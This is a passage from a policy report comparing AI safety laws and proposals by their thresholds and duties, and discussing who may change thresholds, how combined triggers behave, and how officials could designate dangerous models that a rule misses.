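| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Government licence | Before release |
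| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government testing against safety standards | Before internal use and before release |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | New models | NSA review | Before release |
| Cantwell framework | Capability for catastrophic harm | Independent audit against federal standards | Before release |
| Jayapal framework | Being an AI company; high-risk systems | Charter; federal approval of the system | Before operating; before release |
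| 2025 federal bill | Compute | Federal evaluation, with access to code and weights | On request |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Compute; upper tiers add company finances | Reports, audits and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | By deployment, then continuing |
| California, New York and Illinois | Compute; upper tier adds revenue | Transparency report; safety framework | By deployment, then continuing |
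| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | Voluntary government testing | Up to 30 days before limited release |
| EU AI Act | Compute or designation | Notification, self-evaluation and risk reduction | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold |
| China's filing rules | Kind of public service | Security assessment and filing | Before launch |

The American rules with numerical triggers mostly impose lighter duties, while Cantwell and Jayapal would require an audit or approval for models they describe only in words. This is partly because their proposals are outlines, and partly because the figures that lawmakers can easily write into a statute are too crude to justify holding back a product. A statute can partly solve this problem by using a figure to decide which models must first take a short test, and leaving an agency to set the capability threshold for full review.

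### Who may change a threshold

Any threshold will need changing, and the proposals differ on who can change it. Under the 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, as a bill does, so this is hardly easier than passing a new law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets an official raise the figures but not lower them. The European Commission can change its criteria in either direction without new legislation.

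California lies in between, because SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists which companies the law should cover as one of the important early design choices. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risks, while officials check their claims.

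That evidence should help California decide what to require of large developers. It is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold, because most of it will come from companies that the law already covers. If a small laboratory trains a dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, California does not require a transparency report, and officials may never hear of the model. They could test a small random sample of models from below the threshold each year. If several years of tests found no dangerous models, that would be some evidence for leaving the threshold where it was.

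California may soon have more numerical limits to keep up to date. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the state's November recommendations, which will go to the legislature when it returns on 7 December. They would put every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators, so the law would have to define "major". They would also let the state cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same research by two-thirds in a year, a fixed cap would allow three times as much research by the end of that year.

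A federal law could prevent states from making such changes. OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would turn the main state laws into federal law and override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress copied the states' thresholds, only the federal government could correct them.

#### Changing one half of a combined trigger

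Changing one threshold in a combined rule may have less effect than officials expect. In the example with 400 releases, the "and" rule covers 40. If the agency lowered the compute threshold until every release met it, the rule would still cover only the 80 releases that meet the developer trigger. To catch dangerous models from smaller companies, officials would have to lower the spending threshold too. Under an "or" rule, raising one threshold has a limited effect. Even abolishing the compute trigger would reduce coverage only from 100 releases to 80, because the developer trigger would still catch most of them.

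An agency therefore needs the power to raise or lower every threshold in the rule. Congress could limit that power, for example by letting the agency multiply or divide each figure by up to ten without a new law. A yearly review would be reasonable. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, a compute threshold reviewed only every two years could be nine times too high by the time of its review.

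Developers also need time to plan. A new compute threshold could apply only to training runs that start at least 90 days after the announcement. A capability threshold may have to change faster, because officials might learn from an attack that models with a score of 40 are already dangerous. They could apply the new threshold immediately to all models awaiting release, but first review those due to launch within the next month.

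### Designating a model that the rule missed

Even a well-maintained rule will miss some dangerous models, so officials need a way to require review of individual models. The EU already allows the Commission to designate a model below its compute threshold. A review law could go further and let officials delay a model's release while they decide whether to review it.

In the example, 300 releases a year meet neither trigger, and one of them is dangerous. Reviewing all 300 would cost $1.5 billion. If officials instead designated the ten most suspicious for review, with an even chance of including the dangerous one, the reviews would cost $50 million and avert $500 million of harm on average. Designation is therefore well worth having.

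Officials need good tips to do that well. CSIS points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed them on companies that supply computing power. Such a company could report a customer's unusually large training run, but training the small firm's distilled hacking model took so little computation that it would look like an ordinary job. Officials would be more likely to hear about the model from a website that hosts open weights, a security researcher who had tried it, or the firm's own advertising.

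Designation also has to be quick. If the small firm announces its model two weeks before it publishes the weights, a six-week procedure is too slow. A ten-day hold would allow time for the three-day test and a decision on whether to require a full review.

This power is easy to abuse, as the reaction to the order against Fable 5 suggests. The law should require officials to publish the criteria for designation in advance and give the developer written reasons. If officials haven't decided within the ten days, the developer should be free to release the model. The developer should also be able to appeal to someone outside the agency before a longer delay begins.

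If the review confirms the danger, the designation should extend to fine-tuned copies of the model, because the firm could otherwise publish a slightly altered version. The designation should expire after a year unless officials renew it, because by then defenders may have fixed the flaws the model can exploit.
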